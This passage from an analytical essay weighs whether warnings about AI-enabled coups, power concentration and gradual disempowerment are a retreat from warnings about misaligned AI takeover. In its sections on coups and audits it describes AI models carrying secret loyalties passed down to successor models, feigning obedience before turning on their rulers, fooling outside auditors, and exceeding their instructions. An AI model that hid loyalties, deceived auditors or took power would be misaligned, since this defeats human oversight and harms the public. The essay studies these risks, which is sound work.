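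Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for general readers, describes three kinds of permanent dystopia: one that nobody wants but nobody can escape, one that a small group imposes on everyone else, and one that most people mistakenly want. Ord put the total chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from misaligned AI. He gave no separate figure for dystopia, which presumably belongs with the "other" risks of human origin, to which he gave 1 in 50 altogether.

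*Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris published in 2020, shows the same priorities. The sections on political instability and lock-in together take up about 18 minutes of more than two and a half hours, or 11 percent, and most of the rest concerns misalignment. In discussing instability, Garfinkel talked mainly about war. He mentioned damage to democratic institutions only when his interviewer, Howie Lempel, asked whether there were other reasons to worry.

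His discussion of lock-in was closer to the current argument. He said that when machines can do almost all work, most people will have little to offer in exchange for an income, and that this could be bad for political representation. He cited the spread of farming as a precedent, since it seems to have replaced collective decisions with autocracy in many places. But he called these concerns "a lot more nebulous" than the risk of war, and didn't describe anyone who might deliberately take advantage of the change.

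Garfinkel doubted the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky but said he gave them so much attention because they were the most detailed, with over a hundred pages of *Superintelligence* devoted to one particular picture of the danger. He said they had also persuaded the most people to work on AI, including him, and were the version the public had heard. His account is useful evidence of which arguments were emphasized, because he had no reason to exaggerate the importance of the old ones.

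80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, which the organization later replaced with an article on power grabs, points readers who want to study dictatorship to Caplan, to Dafoe's agenda, and to an essay by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann on the dangers of malevolent people in power. It also says that 80,000 Hours is unsure what work on the problem would look like.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman concluded that advanced AI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years. Human institutions drift because their members die, disagree and change their minds. An institution run by AI could store many copies of an exact description of its goals, use error correction to repair damaged copies, and check each new official against the original description. If it also controlled the world's military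 and economic power, nothing on Earth could remove it.

A loyal AI neither dies nor has secret doubts, so it removes both obstacles that had defeated Caplan's dictators. The argument depends on alignment, because an AI that did not share the institution's goals would not preserve them. It applies to good and bad goals alike, and the three writers argued only that lock-in was feasible, not that it was likely or that a small group would cause it. Shulman had worked on AI risk at Yudkowsky's institute around 2010, so at least one person from the original circle was developing the theory before the supposed change of subject.

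### A mention is not emphasis

The critics have a good reply to all of this. Nearly every idea appears somewhere in a large enough literature, and a few old paragraphs don't show that anyone took an idea seriously. What matters is how people weighed the danger when they had to choose. On that question, the record favours the critics more than a list of early quotations would suggest:

| Writer and year | Treatment of rule by a few people | Importance compared with misaligned AI |
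|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1950 | The main danger of the machines he discussed | Higher |
| Bostrom, 2002 | One of three shrieks | Slightly lower |
| Yudkowsky, 2004 | The reason for three of his seven design aims | Much lower |
| Bostrom, 2005 | A danger that a singleton could cause or prevent | Not ranked |
| Caplan, 2008 | A full chapter, with AI in a footnote | Not compared |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Some passages in a book mainly about misalignment | Lower |
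| Alexander, 2015 | A serious concern if AI improves gradually | Much lower in a hard takeoff |
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | A clause in the first principle | Not ranked |
| Dafoe, 2018 | One of a few extreme risks | Not ranked |
| Christiano, 2019 | Absent from both of his scenarios | Not ranked |
| Ord, 2020 | One of three kinds of dystopia | Lower |
| Garfinkel, 2020 | A brief part of the discussion of lock-in | Much less time |
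| Finnveden and colleagues, 2022 | One possible use of lasting institutions | Not ranked |

Only Wiener ranked the danger from human rulers first, and he was writing about computers that could barely play chess. Neither he nor Caplan was part of the group that critics accuse, so they shouldn't count in the pessimists' defence. That leaves Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom raised the danger of concentrated power repeatedly, but his most influential book was about something else. Yudkowsky designed a safeguard against that danger and then told people not to be distracted by politics.

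The people who came after them seem to have learned the same priorities. Clarke and colleagues omitted rule by a small group from their 2020 list of scenarios, and the uneven division of resources MacAskill described would be hard to explain if the topic had always been central.

Defenders can answer that it was reasonable at the time to put little emphasis on power concentration, because there was not much point in arguing over who should control a superintelligence if nobody could. Yudkowsky and Alexander both gave this reason in print, years before language models made obedient AI look plausible. Their reasoning implied that the question of who controls AI would become more important if alignment went well. The later change in emphasis therefore follows partly from the old theory, which is very different from inventing a new danger after a failed prediction.

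But this answer fits some writers better than others. Ord and Garfinkel did not say that human rulers mattered only if alignment succeeded, and Christiano left human rulers out without explaining why. The answer also doesn't justify neglecting dangers that never required a superintelligence. The surveillance tools and autonomous weapons that Dafoe listed would help a dictator even if alignment later failed, and hardly anyone followed up on them.

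Power concentration is therefore an old concern that has recently become a central one. The fifth premise is false if it means that the pessimists had never included power concentration in their case, since Bostrom did so in the paper that founded the field, but it is close to true if it means that the concern did little to support their conclusions. People who took up AI safety because of *Superintelligence* mainly wanted to stop machines from taking power, and the book gave them little reason to make secret loyalties or military coups a research priority.

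Some of the content is new as well. The early writers mostly imagined a group gaining power by owning the first superintelligence after a sudden jump. Davidson and Hadshar describe how it could happen more slowly, with AI systems merely good enough to replace soldiers, officials and engineers. This changes Bostrom's argument about conspirators who can't trust one another. A plot that once needed 60 people might need only a chief executive and the computers he already controls, leaving far fewer accomplices who could betray him.

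## Whether power concentration is an easier claim to defend

The charge of moving the goalposts implies that a warning about human dictators is harder to disprove than a warning about rogue AI. That is true in one respect, because if AI keeps obeying its makers, an AI takeover becomes less likely but an AI-enabled coup does not. However, the two warnings share most of their other premises, and a coup also requires particular people to want power badly enough to attempt one and to trust an AI with an army.

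### The argument for AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. Such AI would remove the need for others' cooperation, and the paper describes three ways this could happen.

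A leader could replace people with AI that openly answers to him. In one example, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because tensions with a rival are rising. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict. Nobody needs to be planning a coup yet. Years later, he gives an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused, and the robots carry it out.

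The AI's loyalty could also be secret, as in the AI Futures Project's story of the chief executive who ends up ruling like a shogun. Each model could pass it to the next until the company's systems are designing equipment for the military. The military may test that equipment carefully, but by then the tampering would be years old, and the company may be the only one whose AI is good enough to find it.

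A few people could have AI far better than anyone else's. Rising costs may leave only a few companies in the race, and once AI does the research, the leader may pull further ahead. Inside that company, most staff would lose access to the most dangerous capabilities for safety reasons, while the chief executive or a senior official could insist on keeping their own access. Such a group might not need AI in the existing army, because it could secretly build its own force.

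These dangers reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI can plant a secret loyalty that outsiders can't detect, and a secretly loyal AI can reserve its best work for the person it serves.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, roughly the same as his figure for AI takeover, and called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might depend on two uncertain steps with a 40 percent chance each, which gives 16 percent, and then wondered whether to go higher because either a company or a president could attempt it. The exact figure deserves little weight, but it is informative that one of the leading researchers on coups considered AI takeover about as likely as a coup, and more important.

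### Premises in common

Davidson has reduced both dangers to three steps, which make the overlap easy to see:

| Misaligned AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|
| Humans develop superhuman AI | Humans develop superhuman AI |
| The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
| The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Both arguments usually assume rapid progress too. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who expect AI to cause extinction tend to think that automated research will soon speed up AI dramatically. Forethought relies on the same acceleration to explain how one project could get far ahead of its rivals. Both arguments also depend on AI being able to replace the people whose cooperation rulers need. A dictator would need it to replace soldiers who hate him and might disobey, and an AI that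 had seized power would need it to replace the human engineers who keep its power stations running.

To see how evidence about these premises affects each danger, suppose someone thinks very capable AI has a 60 percent chance of arriving soon and, if it does, is equally likely to be misaligned or obedient. They think a misaligned AI would have a 40 percent chance of taking over, and a small group with an obedient AI would have a 20 percent chance of seizing power in a coup.

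| | At first | Chance of very capable AI soon falls to 30% | Chance of obedience rises to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 12% | 6% | 4.8% |
| AI-enabled coup | 6% | 3% | 9.6% |
| Either | 18% | 9% | 14.4% |

Doubts about AI progress halve the estimated risks of both takeover and power concentration. Evidence that AIs will obey people cuts the estimated risk of takeover by more than half but the total by only a fifth, because some futures that would have had a rogue AI have a dictator instead. The critics are right to the extent that good news about alignment weakens a pessimist's case less if the pessimist warns of both dangers than if they warn only of takeover.

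Slow AI progress might reduce the risk of AI takeover more than the risk of dictatorship, because a government could use AI for surveillance and policing long before any AI could take over the world. But a slow pace would give courts and legislatures more time to act.

Close competition between companies, which Sacks cited against takeover, also makes some coups harder. Davidson told AXRP that two independent companies would provide much of the protection. Each company's AI could check the other's for secret loyalties, and a military robot running on one company's AI could have an off switch controlled by the other's. But competition is a weaker defence against an ambitious head of state than against an executive, because a president could buy from both companies and demand obedience from both.

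### When the AI only seems obedient

Misaligned AI could still be useful to a plotter, so the example above is too simple. Forethought points out that someone could stage a coup with an AI that was only pretending to be loyal. The coup might well succeed, and the new ruler would stay in charge until the AI turned on him. An AI that openly misbehaved would be much less attractive to a plotter. The 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's models exceeded their instructions should make a sensible plotter hesitate.

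AI obedience is evidence against the warning about loss of control, and disobedience is evidence against the warning about coups, though critics suspect that pessimists would treat either as confirmation. Someone who gave both warnings and raised their estimates of both risks after the 2026 incidents would need some other reason to worry more about coups.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the AXRP podcast, hoped that fear of misalignment would deter executives from giving AIs secret loyalties. A chief executive who succeeds in doing so has learned that an AI can hide a loyalty, so he should wonder whether it is hiding another from him. Filan thought even a 5 percent chance of handing the world to a rogue AI should deter someone who already has a comfortable life.

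Davidson was not convinced. He argued that a company could train its AI to fool outside auditors while holding back more sophisticated tests that the AI had never seen, and that passing those would give the executive some grounds for trust. He also expected companies to deploy their AI widely whether or not anyone was plotting, so a plotter might not be taking much extra risk. But he accepted that a company seriously worried about misalignment would be slower to put its AI into the military, which would make a coup harder. People who take AI takeover seriously are therefore less likely to attempt a coup, and this link between the two dangers favours neither side of the dispute.

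### A more familiar danger

Unlike AI takeovers, coups have happened many times. Forethought counts more than 200 successful ones between 1950 and 2010. Nobody has to explain why a general or a president might want more power, whereas anyone who predicts an AI takeover has to explain how a machine would come to want it. This difference makes power concentration easier to believe and helps explain the subject's appeal to allies outside AI safety.

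However, the track record supports the specific claim less than it seems to. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies. Davidson's best recent examples of democratic decline are Venezuela and Hungary, where elected leaders gradually removed checks on their power. He could not think of an arms manufacturer that had used its weapons to overthrow its own government. The nearest precedents he knew of involved rich American companies in very poor countries, such as when a fruit company arranged a military coup, so he called the idea of a coup by an AI company more speculative.

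A company would also face technical obstacles that a president would not. Modern armed forces use hundreds of systems, and Davidson doubted that anyone could be sure of controlling all of them through a single secretly loyal AI. Contractors might notice flaws in the designs, or someone might invent a better test for secret loyalty five years later and run it on a stored copy of the model. A president could openly ask for loyal machines and claim that the law entitled him to them.

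Past dictatorships ended, which counts against the claim that AI could make one permanent. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually handed power back. He thinks AI would change this, because rulers could use it to replace people who refused to cooperate. He may be right, but the history of coups then supports only the claim that a small group could seize power. People who warn of a permanent dictatorship, like people who warn of AI takeover, have to argue that the future will differ from anything in the past.

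Pessimists who warn about power concentration also have to show that the outcome would be terrible, which nobody has to do for extinction. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) is cautiously optimistic about rule by one or a few people. It argues that people tend to become better under good circumstances, and that nobody's circumstances could be better than those of a ruler with almost perfect power and knowledge. The record of absolute rulers is not encouraging, but they all had rivals who might kill them, so they are imperfect evidence about a ruler with nothing to fear.

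Even pessimists who consider dictatorship very bad have to compare it with AI takeover. Davidson wrote that work on preventing coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people were doing it. One reader replied that on those numbers a coup might be desirable. If a dictatorship destroyed 10 percent of the future's value but ended the race that made AI takeover likely, anyone who put the chance of AI takeover above 10 percent should prefer the dictatorship.

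The best answer to this is that a coup would probably succeed only if an AI takeover was already unlikely. A plotter has to give AI a great deal of power and keep most humans from supervising it, because most humans would oppose him. That gives a misaligned AI an ideal opportunity to take over. If the AI hands power to the plotter anyway, it was probably well aligned, so the coup did little to prevent a takeover. This argument is reasonable, but it shows that claims about power concentration carry their own burden of proof.

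### Gradual disempowerment

The pessimists could also have retreated to gradual disempowerment, which requires neither a rogue AI nor anyone plotting to take power. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues argued that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people. Firms need workers, and governments have to keep enough taxpayers, officials and soldiers willing to cooperate. A culture that left its members unable to support themselves would tend to lose out to others.

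If AI does all of this work better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed for it, and competition favours whoever relies on them least. Losses in one area also cause losses in another. People without wages have less influence over their government, and a culture produced mostly by AI may lead them to think that handing over control is sensible.

In rough notes on the paper, Davidson agreed that most people could lose power this way but doubted that everyone would. He argued that if AI systems work without wages, the income goes to their human owners. If the AIs do earn something, governments can tax it. People with money will still choose what to read and watch. Above all, he could not see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control, since they would have honest AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach an agreement.

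He thought the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment turn into one of the other two dangers. If the advisers are not honest, the underlying problem is misalignment. If they are, a small elite stays in charge, which is power concentration without a coup. He thought it was coherent that everyone could lose power despite well-aligned AI, but much less likely than either of these outcomes. He also saw less reason to work on gradual disempowerment now, because a slow process would leave more time to respond.

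Kulveit replied that an AI can serve an institution without serving the person nominally in charge of it. His example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from officials who collected customs duties for the king in the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in how they raised and spent the money. The present king has almost no say, though the officials still act in his name. Duvenaud gave Wiblin a similar example, asking how kings who once owned everything ended up as figureheads.

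The British monarchy illustrates well how formal power can become empty, but not how power can be lost without anyone noticing. As another reader pointed out, Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France both fought to keep their powers and were executed. Later British kings gave way partly because they knew about those executions. The AI equivalent would be a violent takeover in a few countries followed by surrender elsewhere, which is close to the older account of AI risk.

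Much of the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI did what its developers wanted and settled conflicts between their wishes tolerably well. Davidson thinks AI that did this would make the danger much smaller. If Kulveit is right, evidence about whether AI is obedient bears less on this warning than on any of the others, which is one reason Duvenaud's very high p(doom) is so hard to test. If Davidson is right, pessimists can't avoid such evidence by switching to this warning.

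### Nielsen's argument about power itself

Nielsen goes further than any of these writers, because he thinks it is a mistake to treat who controls superintelligence as fundamental. Superintelligence would make it much faster and easier to discover new technologies. These might include what he calls a "recipe for ruin", something cheap and easy to make that could kill most of humanity. The Vulnerable World Hypothesis is Bostrom's name for the possibility that such a technology exists. An obedient AI would help people find the recipe, just as a rogue one might find it for itself.

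Developers can train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen considers this protection unstable. Armies and open-source groups will want models with fewer restrictions, and the techniques that produce a polite commercial model also help to produce less restricted ones. He thinks alignment research adds to the danger, because well-behaved products attract customers and investment, which bring superintelligence closer.

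Evidence about alignment, whether good or bad, cannot affect this argument, which makes it look very easy to defend. But unlike the other warnings, it depends on the assumption that a cheap and catastrophic technology can be discovered. Nielsen admits that nobody knows of one.

Nielsen acknowledged the strong objection that institutions have usually adapted to new dangers, as they did when governments agreed to protect the ozone layer. He answered that this works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up, and that experts can badly misjudge a sudden change. Admiral William Leahy, for example, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. In a postscript, he raised a better objection. Someone in 5000 BCE imagining a world in which each person had a thousand times as much destructive power would have expected ruin, and would not have foreseen the rule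 of law or the separation of powers. Nielsen still thought it foolish to assume that government would improve fast enough this time.

One of Nielsen's examples gives some support to the optimists. Scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that might evade the immune system, publicly gave up the work and warned others about it before anyone had made one. But only a few experts could have attempted it, and Nielsen is worried about a time when AI gives many more people that ability, so the scientists' voluntary restraint doesn't fully answer his concern.

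Nielsen's argument also conflicts with the warning about coups. The obvious way to keep a recipe for ruin out of the wrong hands is to let very few people use the most capable AI, which is what Davidson fears. Nielsen himself wants to strengthen institutions outside the AI companies. Forethought tries to reconcile the two aims by proposing that auditors, legislators and several branches of government share access to capabilities too dangerous for the public. This might work, but it would be very hard to satisfy someone who feared both wide and narrow access and didn't say what arrangement in between would be acceptable.

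### What would count against each claim

| Claim | Evidence against it | Weak evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover | More capable models deceive people less, in tests known to catch deception | Models are friendly to users |
| AI-enabled coup | Several people must approve military AI's orders, and audits reliably find planted loyalties | No coup has happened yet |
| Power concentration without a coup | Ordinary people still change major decisions against the wishes of the richest | Elections continue |
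| Gradual disempowerment | People take decisions back from AI when they want to, and governments look after citizens who no longer work | Living standards rise |
| Nielsen's claim about power | Defences keep improving faster than dangerous technologies spread | Models obey their developers |

Good behaviour is as weak as evidence against secret loyalty as it is against hidden misalignment, so Barnett and colleagues could fairly make the same complaint about untestable theories. Audits do not yet settle the matter. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes audits that mostly missed loyalties researchers had planted in test models. But a human plot leaves more traces than a goal that arises by accident, because someone has to give instructions and alter the training data, and an employee may reveal it.

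A coup is also a fairly definite event. Extreme power concentration in general is vaguer, and Hadshar acknowledges "high uncertainty around the scope of the issue". A 2026 definition by Stead and Hobbs, which *PowerBench* (2026) cites, helps by requiring that a group acquires power, that others lose it, and that the arrangement becomes entrenched. *PowerBench* tests how much a language model helps users who want to shift power. Such tests could show that models are becoming less useful to these users, but not whether power is becoming more concentrated.

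Gradual disempowerment is even harder to define. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that defines it clearly, and warns that people may not notice the loss of control until they have given up their authority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. By that standard, a company that leaves its purchasing to AI has not permanently disempowered anyone as long as its managers can change the rules. The standard makes the claim clearer, but no observation in the next decade could establish that people will never be able to regain their influence.

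There may be earlier signs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams kept making the important choices as the AI improved, Kulveit and colleagues should become less worried. If team members increasingly approved whatever the AI proposed, the case for gradual disempowerment would be stronger, even if they all earned more than before.

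The people who warn of coups have been the most specific about what would reassure them. Forethought recommends that no single person should be able to command enough military AI to stage a coup, that governments should buy such systems from several independent suppliers, and that outside auditors should be able to inspect models and their training data. Its researchers believe measures like these could reduce the risk to very low levels. If governments adopted them and the same researchers still gave the same odds, critics would have a strong case. Such a list is harder to write for the hidden rule by oligarchs that Hadshar described to Qureshi, because most of the visible safeguards would still be in place.
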